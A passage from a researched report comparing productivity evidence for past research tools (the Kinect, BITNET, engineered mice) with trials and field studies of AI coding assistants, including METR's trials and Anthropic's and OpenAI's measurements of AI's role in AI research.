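On the other hand, if a few rare ideas account for most of the progress, the number of ideas that people try matters a great deal, and easier coding lets them try more. The transformer also consists largely of matrix multiplications, which existing frameworks and chips handled well, so its inventors could test it without first building their own tools. No one knows how much longer it would have taken to appear without TensorFlow.

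### A games controller in the laboratory

Economists have had more success studying tools that suddenly became cheap for only some researchers. In November 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a $150 add-on for its Xbox games console that tracked players' movements in 3D. Within a week a Spanish student had written a free driver that let ordinary computers read its data. Researchers in motion sensing had been using 3D cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000, and writing their own code to clean up the images, trace movement and fill in missing pieces. The Kinect did much of this work, and even a novice could use its output. Of these cases, it is the most similar to a machine-learning framework, because much of what it replaced was programming.

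In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) followed researchers in computer science and electrical engineering from 2007 to 2014. "Insiders" had published on motion sensing before the Kinect launched, and "outsiders" first did so afterwards. They matched each group with other researchers who had a similar record of output, co-authors and topics before the launch, and compared how the groups changed.

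| Group | Papers a year, before and after | Matched researchers, before and after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders (12,549 people) | 1.18 and 1.25 | 1.21 and 1.15 | +9% |
| Outsiders (9,590 people) | 1.07 and 1.68 | 1.09 and 1.02 | +65% |

The number of distinct topics that a researcher covered in a year also rose, by 5% for insiders and 43% for outsiders, relative to the matched groups. Output followed the same pattern when papers were weighted by citations, so the extra papers do not seem to have been worse.

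The 65% is much less reliable than the 9%. A researcher counts as an outsider only if she published on motion sensing after the launch, and someone who wrote many papers in that period is more likely to have included one on motion sensing. Suppose a robotics professor wins a large grant in 2011, doubles her output and happens to use a Kinect in one paper. She enters the outsider group because her output rose, and the study then counts that rise as an effect of the Kinect. Matching researchers on earlier output doesn't prevent this error.

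Outsiders also published 36% more on subjects other than motion sensing. Furman and Teodoridis interpret this as the Kinect benefiting the rest of the outsiders' work, but selection would produce the same result if researchers who were already publishing more were also more likely to take up motion sensing. The results for insiders don't have this problem because those researchers qualified as insiders before the Kinect existed.

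By Amdahl's law, publishing 9% more papers corresponds to saving about 8% of the work on an average paper. The saving on papers that used the Kinect was probably larger, since insiders also wrote about other things and some may never have used a Kinect. Its low price may explain part of the effect, but Furman and Teodoridis doubt that it was the main cause, because both well-funded and poorer universities gained highly cited papers.

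An earlier paper by Teodoridis on the same event, *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, examined who worked with whom. After the Kinect came out, teams had less need for a motion-sensing specialist to write the tracking code and were more likely to include specialists from other areas.

### Email between universities

BITNET was an early computer network that let universities exchange email and files. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006; journal version 2008) covers 270 American universities and seven leading electrical-engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. Three of the universities had BITNET in 1981, and 225 had it by 1990. The study compares pairs of universities that were both on the network with pairs in which one or neither was.

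Once both members of a pair had joined, they were about 40% more likely to publish together in a given year. Such collaborations were rare, so the increase was roughly 7 more collaborating pairs a year for every 10,000 connected pairs.

Universities chose when to join, and an ambitious one might have sought both network access and new partners. Agrawal and Goldfarb therefore adjusted for each university's research spending and number of doctoral students in the field. They also found that collaboration between two universities did not rise before both had joined, or when only one did. Both results fit an effect of the network, since it could connect two universities only if both were on it. They could not completely rule out other causes.

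The benefits were uneven. The researchers ranked universities by their earlier federal grants and divided them into three equal groups. The increase was 133% for pairs of one top and one middle-ranked university, and it was greatest when the two were close together, like MIT and Northeastern University in the Boston area. Pairs of top universities showed no significant increase. Only middle-ranked universities published more in total, perhaps because their staff could now analyse data from expensive equipment at a better-funded neighbour.

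Agrawal and Goldfarb warn that they cannot say whether BITNET raised productivity overall, so the 40% does not establish a gain in research speed. They had no complete measure of the effort that went into the papers, and a fixed set of journals has limited room. The seven journals printed 1,989 papers in 1981 and 1,401 in 1991. If one university got more papers in, another usually got fewer, so the study could detect a change in who did the research but not an increase in the total.

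Patents have no such limit. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after their university joined BITNET, mostly in teams of people who had not patented together before. An earlier version of the paper reports no increase among company inventors without university connections, or in patents with little relation to science. These results are better evidence that the network led to additional inventions, though some of the increase could come from people patenting work they would previously only have published.

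### Cheaper access to engineered mice

In biology, geneticists use genetically altered mice as tools to study disease. *Onco* mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer, and *Cre-lox* methods let researchers turn a chosen gene on or off in one kind of tissue. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on both, and academics who wanted to use the mice faced costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency. Afterwards an academic could get a mouse by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

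Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used these agreements as a natural experiment. Biologists normally announce a new strain of mouse in a paper, which later users cite, so citations give a rough count of how much research used that mouse. The sample contained 130 papers on Onco and Cre-lox mice, and 2,041 on mice that the agreements did not affect. In lecture slides titled *Économie de la science* (2016), Aghion gave these estimates of how citations changed for the first group relative to the second:

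| Citations counted | Change after the agreements |
|---|---|
| All | +30% |
| Senior author had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| Senior author had cited the mouse before | +14%, not statistically significant |
| Keywords new to research on that mouse | +26% |
| Keywords already in use | −8%, not statistically significant |

The overall gain was 22% in the first three years and 43% in the following three. It was 27% for Onco mice and 47% for Cre-lox mice, which had been much harder to get. If the agreements caused the gains, the effect should be larger where they removed a larger obstacle, so this difference makes a coincidence less likely.

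The difference between newcomers and previous users is less certain. When the researchers allowed the two groups of mice to follow different trends, the immediate jump shrank to about 15%, and citations then grew about 5% a year faster than before. This extra growth was almost the same for new senior authors (5.2%) as for previous ones (4.6%). Newcomers still had a larger immediate jump, but it wasn't statistically significant.

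More citations to these mice may not mean more biology research overall, because some scientists who took up a Cre-lox mouse would otherwise have used a different mouse. There were about 16 unaffected papers for every affected one, so such switching would barely lower the comparison group's average. The estimate for the affected mice could therefore be accurate even if the total amount of research hardly changed. Murray and colleagues also found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, although weaker patents could have discouraged it.

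### From cameras and mice to software

Only the Kinect study comes close to measuring research speed, and its most credible figure is 9%. No one can calculate pass-through for any of these tools, because nobody measured how much the Kinect sped up data collection or how much BITNET sped up data exchange.

All three studies found signs that a cheaper tool changed who took part in research or who worked together, and the Kinect and mouse studies also found a wider range of topics. Frameworks probably had a similar effect. A trial that times experienced programmers at their usual work would miss it.

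However, removing one barrier to research does not help much if another remains. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences and found that large technology companies and the top 50 universities took a growing part in AI research after 2012, when free frameworks were spreading. They connect the trend to unequal access to computing power, which modern AI research needs in ever larger amounts and which free software such as PyTorch does not provide. The Kinect reduced both the programming work and the cost of equipment, so its effect on outsiders may be a poor guide to what software alone can do.

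Software tools are also harder to study this way. The mouse agreements covered some strains but not others, and BITNET reached universities one at a time. A framework reaches everyone at once and then improves every few months, so there is no stable comparison group without it. The best opportunities are likely to come from staged releases or temporary blocks unrelated to research.

Such a study would also need to run for several years. Collaboration over BITNET rose most in the second and third years after both universities joined, and the effect of the mouse agreements nearly doubled after the third year. People need time to find partners, learn an unfamiliar method and finish a project they would not have started before.

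## AI coding assistants in trials and in the field, 2021 to 2026

Researchers began testing AI coding assistants almost as soon as the tools appeared, whereas nobody seems to have run a randomized trial of a machine-learning framework. The assistants changed so quickly that by the time most studies came out, many programmers had already replaced the tool being studied. Findings from 2022 and 2026 may therefore disagree simply because they are about different kinds of tool.

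### From completing lines to carrying out tasks

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, previewed its Copilot assistant in 2021 and launched it in June 2022. Copilot read the code around the cursor and suggested the next few lines, which the programmer could accept or ignore. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) call this kind of tool "autocomplete".

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, programmers could also describe a problem in words, but they usually had to copy the answer into their own files. In September 2023 Copilot and Cursor, a code editor built around AI, added chat to the editor itself.

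The next assistants were agents, which search the project, edit several files, run the tests and try again if any fail. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), the first coding assistant with agent features appeared in 2024, and nearly every major AI provider had released one by the spring of 2025. Demirer and colleagues call an agent *synchronous* if the developer watches and approves its work as it goes, and *asynchronous* if it works alone on a remote computer and returns a finished set of changes for review.

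Autocomplete speeds up typing and some lookups, while an agent can also take over much of the searching, debugging and testing. Agents therefore affect a larger share of the work, which raises the limit on overall speedup under Amdahl's law, but they also leave the developer with more unfamiliar code to check.

### The first trials

In the best-known early trial, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers to write a basic web server in JavaScript and gave about half of them Copilot. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so Copilot users took 56% less time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%), or worked 2.3 times as fast. This task suits a language model unusually well because so many people have published web servers. The programmers could also see the tests their code had to pass, which is rarely possible in real work. In a later trial at Google,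 Paradis and colleagues found a smaller time saving of 21% on a different assigned task.

Cui and colleagues studied developers doing their ordinary work. They combined three trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which a randomly chosen share of 4,867 developers got access to Copilot. Those with access completed 26% more *pull requests*, with a confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes for the shared code, usually for a colleague to review first. This measure is imperfect because developers can raise it by dividing the same work into smaller pieces.

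### METR's trial of early 2025

METR designed a trial to avoid both problems by using real work that developers had defined before they knew whether they could use AI for it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were ten years old and had over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

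The trial handled each task in the same way:

1. The developer chose a real bug or feature from the project, or a part of one, that should take at most two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. METR flipped a simulated coin to decide whether to allow AI.
4. The developer did the work, submitted it for review and made any changes the reviewer wanted.
5. The developer reported the time spent before and after the review.

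When METR allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best coding models. Without AI, they could still use search engines and their normal editors. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
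| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken 80. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), so they seem to have misjudged the effect of AI in particular.

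Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks at roughly ten-second intervals to estimate how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and the rest writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. AI also slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. Many said it lacked knowledge they had never written down, such as why the project did something in an odd way.

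Sixteen people is a small sample, and the interval nearly reaches zero. Inexperience with Cursor may not explain the slowdown, because the 44% of developers who had used it before were slowed down about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Developers may also have done more with AI than the task required, since they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. The evidence on this is mixed, because those who reported expanding their tasks were slowed down less.

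The result applies to experts using early-2025 tools on mature code they knew well. Becker and colleagues wrote that AI tools could still greatly speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. Much research code, such as a short script for one experiment, is closer to those cases, although a laboratory's main training system may resemble the projects in the trial.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

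METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February. The trial included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were newer and smaller than those in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
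| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

A minus sign here means less time, so both groups were faster with AI. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the result as a proven 18% boost. Both intervals include zero, and METR described its data as only very weak evidence of how much the tools had improved.

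The main reason is the selection effect described earlier, in which developers stayed out of the trial or withheld tasks to avoid working without AI. When METR surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, seven would take 5% less time and three would take half the time. If she submits only the first seven to the trial, the measured saving is 5%. Across all ten, AI would cut her work from 20 hours to 16.3, a saving of 18.5%.

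Developers also dropped tasks after METR had randomly assigned them to allow or forbid AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. If developers tend to abandon tasks that turn out to be long, the completed ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

Using several agents at once also makes it hard to measure how long a task takes. Suppose a developer spends five minutes giving an agent a task, works on something else for 40 minutes and then spends five minutes checking the result. The task took 50 minutes from start to finish but only ten minutes of her attention. Reporting 50 minutes would hide most of the benefit, while reporting ten would leave out any time she lost by switching between tasks.

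Interviews with the developers persuaded METR that AI was probably helping them more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the newer data suggest "material acceleration". That judgement is reasonable because most of the known biases would hide a speedup, but it doesn't establish how large the speedup is.

METR has since relied more on surveys. From February to April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew how badly people had misjudged the effect in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect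 public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That figure measures the company's progress, not the time its developers save.

### A company that set out to double its output

As trials became harder to run, researchers turned to records of what programmers produce. These records cover many more people and months than trials do, but the programmers chose when to start using AI.

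*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that placed no limits on its developers' use of AI tools. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

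Some of this increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then grew with further use. The later growth is harder to attribute to AI, because developers who write more code for other reasons will also use the tools more.

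The size of the effect also depends on the method. Two alternative methods, which compared users only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains after adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The methods differ in how they treat the steep rise across the company in early 2026. AI tools wrote most of the company's code by then, so a method that attributes the shared rise to the time period rather than to AI probably underestimates AI's effect.

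Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was 12% and not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding that AI helped little or not at all in large, mature projects, though the newer repositories also used more modern languages, which may explain some of the difference.

The extra output cost money. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, spending per pull request rose from less than $2 to about $19.

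### From lines of code to software that people use

Demirer and colleagues used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to measure the gain at each stage of producing software. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active one year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, and a *release* is a packaged version that other people can install.

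| Output per developer | Effect of autocomplete | Effect of synchronous agents | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

The last column also includes asynchronous agents, except in the row for releases, because those agents cannot publish a release. The increase in commits, about 180%, is the sum of 36%, 109% and 34%. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so nobody observed the whole gain in one group of developers.

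The percentages also give every developer equal weight, however little they program. Going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% increase, the same as going from 100 to 200. Among the most active quarter of developers, synchronous agents raised commits by 62%, which is probably a better guide to the agents' effect on professionals.

The figure for releases is less certain than the others because it covers only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. It was 29% for users of Claude Code and close to zero for users of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's synchronous agent. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether this difference came from the tools or from the people who chose them.

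People may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Docker may itself help people work faster, so 23% may overstate the bias. It is still far below the 109% increase for synchronous agents.

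Three app stores received more new software, but the total number of downloads or ratings that each month's new releases received in their first three months did not rise in any of them. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. On Google's app store for Android phones, new apps recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000 after a long decline. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%.

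### Why the gain shrinks

*Review* is the most visible bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the company handled most of the increase with AI review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

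At other companies, coding agents seem to have caused delays. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard examined records from more than 700 companies, as reported in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After companies introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the average time to merge a pull request rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often. The number and size of completed items in the companies' task-tracking systems did not change significantly.

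Less human review of each change could mean more faults. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, which suggests that quality did not fall sharply. But this measure misses unnoticed faults, which are harder to spot when people read a smaller share of the code.

*Integration* also takes human effort. Somebody has to fit the new code into the rest of the program, test the whole and decide when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues model this as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with a fixed amount of human effort. If output at one stage becomes G times larger, output at the next becomes

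(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times larger. The 0.75 is the weight on the earlier stage's output, and the 0.25 is the weight on human effort. The exponents follow from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%.

Autocomplete raised the number of lines 3.28-fold. Applying the formula repeatedly gives these predictions:

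| Stage | Predicted increase | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The fit is good, but Demirer and colleagues chose the two parameters to match these same five results. Autocomplete might also have inflated the number of lines without adding much useful code, which would produce a similar decline.

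Synchronous agents produced 109% more commits and 65% more pull requests, whereas the formula predicts only 32% and 20% from their increase in lines of code alone. They probably exceeded the prediction because agents also help with later stages, for example by describing changes and preparing them for review. This is some evidence that AI affects a growing share of the work, as it would have to for AI to break from the pattern of earlier tools. So far, the growth has carried over only weakly to releases.

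Limited demand may explain why downloads did not rise. People have limited time for apps, so doubling the number of new ones does not necessarily double the number of users. Some developers may also be writing programs for themselves that nobody else needs. In that case, flat downloads would be weak evidence of whether the tools work. Downloads are also a poor measure of research code, which may be valuable even if only one laboratory runs it.

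The evidence is mostly against the idea that the early counts are inflated because AI makes pull requests easier to open, which could lead developers to submit four small ones instead of one large one. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than pull requests as a whole. Demirer and colleagues found no fall in lines per commit. However, AI can write longer code for the same function, so even a larger pull request may accomplish less than one did before.

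The 30% increase in releases, by contrast, could understate the gain in finished software, because a team that publishes a new version every month may keep doing so even if each version contains twice as many improvements.

### Beside FORTRAN and development environments

The table below converts each result to a multiple of speed, cost savings or output. A value of 2 means half the time or cost for the same work, or twice the output, and a value below 1 means the tool slowed people down.

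| Tool and source | Unit | Multiple | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN, Service Bureau Corporation | Cost of writing and debugging a program | 4 | Company records |
| FORTRAN, General Motors | Total cost of a programming assignment | 2.5 | Company records |
| Strongest and weakest tools, COCOMO II | Effort for a project of fixed size | 1.5 | Model fitted to past projects |
| Java and Groovy in an IDE, Petersen and colleagues | Time on two small tasks | About 2 | Experiment in which 23 students used both |
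| Copilot, Peng and colleagues | Time on one set task | 2.3 | Trial randomized by person |
| AI tools of early 2025, Becker and colleagues | Time on real tasks | 0.84 | Trial randomized by task |
| AI tools of late 2025, METR | Time on real tasks | 1.22 and 1.04 | The same, with many tasks missing |
| Copilot, Cui and colleagues | Pull requests | 1.26 | Randomized trials at three companies |
| AI tools, He and colleagues | Pull requests | 1.46 | Before and after, with a comparison group |
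| Docker, Demirer and colleagues | Commits | 1.23 | Matched developers |
| AI tools combined, Demirer and colleagues | Commits | 2.8 | Matched developers |
| AI tools combined, Demirer and colleagues | Releases | 1.3 | Matched developers |

The fairest comparison between AI and another kind of tool is with Docker, because Demirer and colleagues used nearly the same method and the same unit for both. The multiple for commits was 2.1 for synchronous agents alone and 1.23 for Docker. The two METR trials can also be fairly compared with each other, at least for the direction of change, because their designs were almost identical.

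FORTRAN's fourfold saving can be compared, cautiously, with the METR results. Both cover writing and debugging programs that somebody needed, and neither counts extra output as a gain. By these figures, FORTRAN helped far more, but the true gap is likely to be smaller. FORTRAN's users had probably chosen the jobs that suited it best, while METR's second trial lost many of the tasks that suited AI best.

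Comparing FORTRAN's 4 with the 2.8 for commits would be misleading, because the 4 is the saving on a given program, while the 2.8 covers everything people produced, including work they would once have skipped. A closer match to the 2.8 is Ryckman's estimate that FORTRAN made the computing load at General Motors Research grow at least three times as fast as it otherwise would have, although that estimate measures computing load rather than commits.

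None of the AI studies has a figure comparable to COCOMO's 1.5, because that figure describes the effort for a whole project with a fixed number of lines, and AI tools change how many lines people write. The IDE experiment is closer to the trial by Peng and colleagues, since both timed people on small tasks chosen by the researchers. But the IDE experiment measured the effect of a typed language within an IDE, not the effect of the IDE itself.

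Every multiple also depends on what people were using before. FORTRAN's fourfold gain was over assembly language. When developers in METR's trials had to work without AI, they still had a compiler, a debugger, a search engine and decades of free libraries, so AI could only save time on the work those tools had left.

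## AI assistants in AI research itself, 2025 and 2026

A software developer is mostly done once the program works, but AI researchers use programs to run experiments, and someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. Of the four main parts of AI research, the evidence that AI helps is much stronger for writing code and for running and repairing experiments than for choosing what to try and judging results.

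Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the assistants, use them in their own research and publish their own measurements. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public information on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### Writing code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it previewed Claude Code in February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code. Anthropic considers it conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because the rest of the code includes files that other programs generate. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their estimate also covers scripts and experimental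 code.

The typical engineer at Anthropic was also merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code and people typed the rest, each engineer would have been writing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024. If Claude wrote 90%, each would have been writing 0.8 times as much. The first figure is hard to believe, so Claude's true share is probably closer to the leaders' estimate.

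Even a share of 100% would not show how much time anyone saved. Suppose an engineer used to spend an hour writing 50 lines, and now spends 20 minutes explaining the job to Claude and 40 minutes correcting what it produces. Claude's share has risen from 0 to 100%, but the job still takes an hour. FORTRAN's compiler wrote nearly all the machine instructions in its users' programs, yet at General Motors the total cost of an assignment fell by a factor of only 2½.

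The volume of code is not a much better measure. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that people would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but the company probably would not have paid someone to do that.

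In a March 2026 survey of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as with no AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes fixes like those 800. The company expected the true gain to be somewhat below fourfold. In an earlier Anthropic survey, employees had reported a productivity gain of 50%.

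*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that a true fourfold gain would be a reason to expect very advanced AI much sooner, and suggests that a third party should run such surveys. METR (2026) also questioned a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, citing its own research on how badly people calibrate such answers. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options, and objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drops that objection, taking into account changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report.

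### Running and repairing experiments

Anthropic gives each new model the same test of one part of AI research. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would take four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

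The 52 measures how fast the finished code runs, not how quickly Claude finished the job, so it is not a task speedup in the sense used so far. It also depends on how much waste the starting code contained, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. A laboratory's main training code has usually been tuned for years, so it has much less waste to remove. The test does show a large improvement between models on the same problem, scored by measured running time.

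Repairs to real experiments are harder to score. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. This is a single example that Anthropic selected. The company also reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but it used another Claude model to classify which sessions had succeeded.

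OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports less direct signs of the same change. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, that number measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs all night on a hopeless approach also raises it. Experiments per active experimenter were at a record high in August too, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, so better tools may not be the main reason.

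The best independent evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The first question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

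Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, GPU time, full web access and $3,000 for model use. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference, and researchers who did the original work would then grade it.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing. People patched a fault in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but never helped with the experiments. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators what would happen, and 9 of 11 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

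### Choosing what to try

The authors who graded the work thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents followed up badly, testing each hypothesis on small, artificial or hand-picked data, dropping it when the test failed and moving to something less ambitious. The personas agent had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods, but it settled on the first method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that what it had been asked to build could not work.

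Neither agent started over, although both had plenty of time and each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues blame a lack of creative problem-solving, though some of them thought the agents had reasoned badly or become fixed on one idea. The assignment may also have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

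Agents have done far better when given a numerical score to raise. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, reaching 70% would close half of the gap. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses and closed 97%.

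The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people working 40 hours each would have put in a tenth of that time, so the comparison was not of equal effort. Humans had also chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Still, the agents had to come up with experiments themselves, and theirs were good. Unlike the agents on the NeurIPS questions, they could use a score to check whether each attempt had brought them closer to the goal.

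Anthropic has also tried to measure how well Claude makes smaller research decisions. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared that suggestion with the researcher's. It picked the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

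These are moments when the human had chosen poorly, so her choice was easy to improve on. On 127 other moments when the human's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one in five of a researcher's decisions were poor, always following the model would have improved on her own choice about 29% of the time. Following every suggestion would therefore be harmful, but the assistant is still useful to someone who can recognise the good ones.

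OpenAI's records suggest that its researchers rarely leave choices of this kind to agents. The company sorted its agents' output by the kind of research work it served and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. Planning takes fewer words than coding, so its share would be small even if researchers often delegated it. But OpenAI also states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

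### Judging results

The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal could exist. He called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers complained that the writing hid what the agent had done.

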